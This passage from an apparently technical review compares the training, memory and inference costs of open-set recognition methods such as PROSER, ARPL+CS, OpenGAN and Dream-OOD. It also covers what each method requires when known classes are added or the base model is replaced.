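| PROSER | 1 | Ordinary training, fine-tuning, choice of bias | No | Five dummy outputs | Five more logits |
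| AOSR | 2 classifiers | Ordinary training, weighting of random points, second classifier | No | New K+1 classifier on the features | A pass through the new classifier |
| ARPL+CS | 3: classifier, generator, discriminator | One joint stage | No | Reciprocal points replace the weights | Almost none |
| DIAS | 4: classifier, Copycat, generator, discriminator | One joint stage | No | None | None |
| OpenGAN | 3: classifier, generator, discriminator | Ordinary training, GAN, choice of checkpoint | Yes | None | A pass through the discriminator |
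| Dream-OOD | 2: image encoder, classifier | Encoder, image generation, classifier | No | A small "known or unknown" output | The energy score and a small network |

The "Yes" for OpenGAN also applies to OpenGAN-0. Dream-OOD needs a pretrained diffusion model instead of real outliers.

The table leaves out tuning, which can multiply the amount of training required. For example, Kong and Ramanan tried weights for *OpenGAN*'s generated features from 0.05 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05, which takes 18 training runs for each set of outliers.

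### How much an extra output weighs

The small network in Vaze and colleagues' main comparison computes 128 features per image. With six known classes, its output layer has 6 × 128 = 768 weights. One dummy output adds 128 weights, for a total of 896, and PROSER's five dummy outputs add 640, for a total of 1,408. OSRCI adds no weights because its extra logit is a constant.

ARPL+CS stores one reciprocal point per class, which again makes 6 × 128 = 768 numbers. Its distances also cost about as much as ordinary logits, because expanding the formula gives

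$$d_k(x)=\frac{\lVert f(x)\rVert^2+\lVert P^k\rVert^2}{m}-\Big(1+\frac2m\Big)f(x)\cdot P^k$$

The classifier computes the squared length of $f(x)$ once for all classes and can store the squared length of each $P^k$ in advance. It then computes only one dot product per class, as an ordinary output layer does.

Five dummy outputs nearly double the size of the output layer in this example, but that layer is a tiny part of the network. *OPAL* (2026), which proposes a more interpretable output layer, reports that an ordinary output layer has between 0.04% and 1.74% as many parameters as the network beneath it and uses less than 0.015% as much computation. The relative increase from adding an output also shrinks as the number of known classes grows. With 1,000 known classes, one more output makes the layer 0.1% larger.

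### Costs paid once, in training

When Vaze and colleagues retrained ARPL+CS, one split of TinyImageNet took 7.5 hours, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary classifier, so all five splits take 37.5 hours instead of 12.5. They trained both on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 12 GB of memory.

Some of the threefold difference comes from Chen and colleagues' training procedure. For each batch, it updates the discriminator once, the generator once and the classifier twice, whereas ordinary training updates only the classifier, once. Some also comes from the batch size. Vaze and colleagues trained the ordinary classifier on batches of 128 images but ARPL+CS on batches of 64, which gave better results but doubled the number of batches per epoch.

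Memory was a bigger problem with high-resolution images. For the birds, cars and aircraft of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, Vaze and colleagues used images of 448 by 448 pixels, 196 times as many pixels as in a CIFAR-10 image. With ARPL+CS, they could fit a batch of only 2 on a 12 GB GPU and a batch of 16 on four 24 GB GPUs, which is 6 GB per image in both cases. At that rate, the batches of 32 that they used for the ordinary classifier would need 192 GB.

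Training ARPL+CS on the four GPUs took a week, while the ordinary classifier and ARPL without generated samples each took one to two days. ARPL+CS scored slightly below ARPL without generated samples. The small batches may have contributed, so the result is weak evidence about the samples themselves, but it does show that an operator could spend several more days on training without getting a better score.

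ARPL+CS needs so much memory because its generator produces full-size images and learns from two other networks. To update the generator, the GPU must hold the intermediate results of the generator, the discriminator and the classifier. GPUs with more memory now allow larger batches, but they do not reduce the number of updates. DIAS probably needs at least as many resources to train as ARPL+CS with the same classifier, because Moon and colleagues also update the classifier twice in each cycle and add a Copycat of the same size.

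OSRCI adds a different kind of computation, because it searches for each generated image separately. If a search takes 100 steps, as in the example script for digits, 6,400 images require 640,000 forward and backward passes through the generator and the classifier. Neal and colleagues trained their classifiers for 30 epochs, which on six classes of CIFAR-10 means 900,000 such passes through the classifier alone. The search was therefore a large part of the total computation in 2018, but it would be a much smaller part with the 600 epochs used in the later retest.

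PROSER uses neither the GAN nor the search. It uses half of each batch for mixtures and half for known images, so no image passes through the early layers more than once, and a batch takes no more computation than in ordinary training. However, only half of the images in each batch train the classifier to recognise the known classes.

Zhou and colleagues compared training times on MNIST, including the time spent training generators and producing samples. PROSER's training time was of the same order of magnitude as those of an ordinary classifier and OpenMax, though these times could still differ by a factor of several. OSRCI took longest, followed by GFROSR. The times were plotted on a logarithmic scale.

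More recent measurements also show that generating images takes longer than generating features. On 100 ImageNet classes, NPOS took only slightly longer to train than an ordinary classifier, while Dream-OOD took more than three times as long. VOS draws unlikely feature vectors from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to each class. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports that training with VOS took 8.2 hours, about as long as ordinary training, while training with a GAN took 13.4 hours.

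Generating features can be slow, though. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that generating one mini-batch of outliers takes 0.021 to 3.371 seconds with VOS and 0.027 to 4.695 seconds with NPOS. At 3.371 seconds per batch, generation alone would take an hour and a half in an epoch of 1,600 batches.

One way to limit this is to do as much of the work as possible in advance. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* analyses the shape of the known classes in feature space once per epoch, which spreads the work over about 1,600 batches with 100 ImageNet classes. Each batch then needs only a short search for each generated vector.

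OpenGAN's networks are small because they work on the features of an already trained classifier. The discriminator and the generator take up about 2 MB each, compared with about 11 MB and 14 MB in the version that works on pixels. HRNet, the segmentation network that supplies the features, takes up 250 MB.

The training data can be much larger than these networks. For the street scenes, Kong and Ramanan stored HRNet's features for all the outlier pixels so that they could shuffle them freely. At 720 four-byte features for each of 44 million pixels, that comes to about 127 GB.

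### Costs paid on every prediction

A small delay on every prediction can eventually add up to more time than a long training run. On a TinyImageNet split, ARPL+CS takes five hours (18,000 seconds) longer to train than the ordinary classifier. A detector that adds one millisecond to each prediction adds the same amount of time after 18 million predictions. A camera system that processes 30 images per second makes that many predictions in about a week.

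Most of the methods in the table add far less than a millisecond to inference. In the example with 128 features, PROSER's five dummy outputs add 640 multiplications. ARPL+CS no longer needs its generator or discriminator, and DIAS only compares the highest probability with its threshold.

OpenGAN adds more, because every feature vector has to pass through the discriminator. For image classification, this network has five layers, which reduce 512 features to 512, 256, 128 and 64 numbers and finally to a single score. The number of multiplications is

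$$512\cdot512+512\cdot256+256\cdot128+128\cdot64+64=434{,}240$$

The discriminator sits on top of an 18-layer classifier with about 11 million weights. It would add 4% to the computation if the classifier used each weight only once per image, but the classifier uses most of them many times, so the actual increase is smaller.

In segmentation, the discriminator runs at many positions in the same image. Kong and Ramanan's training set has about 127,000 labelled positions per street scene. With 720 features at each, the discriminator needs about 540,000 multiplications per position, or 69 billion per image. Kong and Ramanan expect it to add minimal computation because it is small, and HRNet already needs a lot of computation. But the discriminator's share of the running time could be much larger than its share of the memory, which is under 1%.

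Methods that generate images at test time need the most computation per prediction. Yue and colleagues' counterfactual test, for instance, generates one image for each known class, so the computation grows with the number of known classes.

A score that needs no generated samples can be more elaborate than the maximum logit and still take little computation. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) proposes one for tasks such as identifying faces, whales and speakers. For K classes and d features, the number of steps in its main calculation is proportional to K × d, as in an ordinary output layer. The basic version needs no tuning, and the full version is adjusted once, before deployment.

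### When a known class is added

For most of these methods, the lasting burden is that the operator may have to repeat the whole training procedure whenever the known classes change. An extra 128 weights make no practical difference to a deployed model.

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize cats, dogs and horses, and the operator wants to add donkeys. An ordinary classifier needs one more output and some training on labelled donkey images. The operator then has to set a new threshold for the maximum logit score. A simple way, which needs no unknown-class images, is to choose a value that 95% of validation images from the known classes score above. With 1,000 such images, the operator sorts their maximum logits and places the threshold just above the 50th lowest.

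Adding a new class, such as donkeys, takes more care with a K+1 classifier trained on generated images. Some of the images that OSRCI made by altering horses may look like donkeys, and keeping them in class K+1 will train the classifier to reject donkeys. The operator therefore has to filter the old images or generate new ones. The generator was not trained on donkeys, so it also needs further training before a search can start from a donkey image.

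PROSER makes new mixtures in every batch, so it has no stored samples to clean up. Adding a fourth class raises the number of possible class pairs from three to six, and the mixtures cover the new pairs automatically. The operator still has to fine-tune the network and choose the bias again.

Adding a class to ARPL+CS requires a new reciprocal point and training the generator and discriminator on the new images. Starting from the existing weights might save time, but repeating the joint training is safest. For DIAS, the threshold also changes with the number of classes, falling from 53.3% for six to 52.1% for seven. The operator can calculate the new threshold without any data, but the classifier needs retraining.

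OpenGAN's discriminator has learned to accept only the original classes. If the operator adds a donkey class to the classifier without retraining the discriminator, the discriminator may reject every donkey before the classifier's new output can be used. The operator also needs to check that the real outliers contain no donkeys, since these would now be wrongly labelled as unknown.

### Replacing the base model

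A new base model computes different features, even if it produces the same number of them, so PROSER's dummy outputs, AOSR's second classifier, OpenMax's Weibull models and OpenGAN's discriminator won't work with it. Kong and Ramanan rightly present OpenGAN's ability to build on existing networks as an advantage, but each time the network is replaced, the operator has to extract all the features again, train a new GAN and choose a new checkpoint.

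Generated images are easier to reuse than generated features, because any classifier can take an image as input. An operator can reuse Dream-OOD's images to train the next classifier, which partly makes up for the large amount of computation needed to generate them. *GOOD* needs only about a fifth as many images as Dream-OOD, but it uses a classifier to steer their generation, so old images may suit a new classifier less well. OSRCI's images may have the same problem, because they mark the boundary of the classifier that guided the search.

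The maximum logit score also needs a new threshold when the model changes, because training does not fix the overall level of the logits. A threshold of 5 might accept nearly all known images with one network and almost none with another. Setting the threshold takes one pass over the validation images. Methods that train on generated samples also need a new threshold, but they have to repeat at least part of their training first.

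Retraining a classifier can also change its predictions for known images, so the operator has to retest its accuracy on the known classes as well as test its ability to reject unknown ones. Adding OpenGAN to an existing classifier avoids this because the classifier stays frozen.

### Working with a frozen model

An operator who cannot change the classifier, for instance because a supplier provides it, can still use the maximum logit score, which needs only the logits. Vaze and colleagues applied it directly to a downloaded ImageNet classifier, but had to fine-tune the same classifier for 10 epochs to use ARPL. If the operator can also read the features, they can use OpenGAN or AOSR, though OpenGAN still requires real outliers.

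PROSER, OSRCI, ARPL+CS and DIAS all change the classifier's weights. An operator could train a separate classifier with one of them and use it only to reject unknown inputs, but would then have to run two networks on every image. If the second network is as large as the first, this doubles the computation per prediction, far more than any of the output layers above would add.

Some suppliers provide only the class probabilities. The operator can use these to recover the differences between the logits but not their absolute values, so it cannot compute even the maximum logit score. The operator can still threshold the largest probability, but any better detector has to work from the images themselves.
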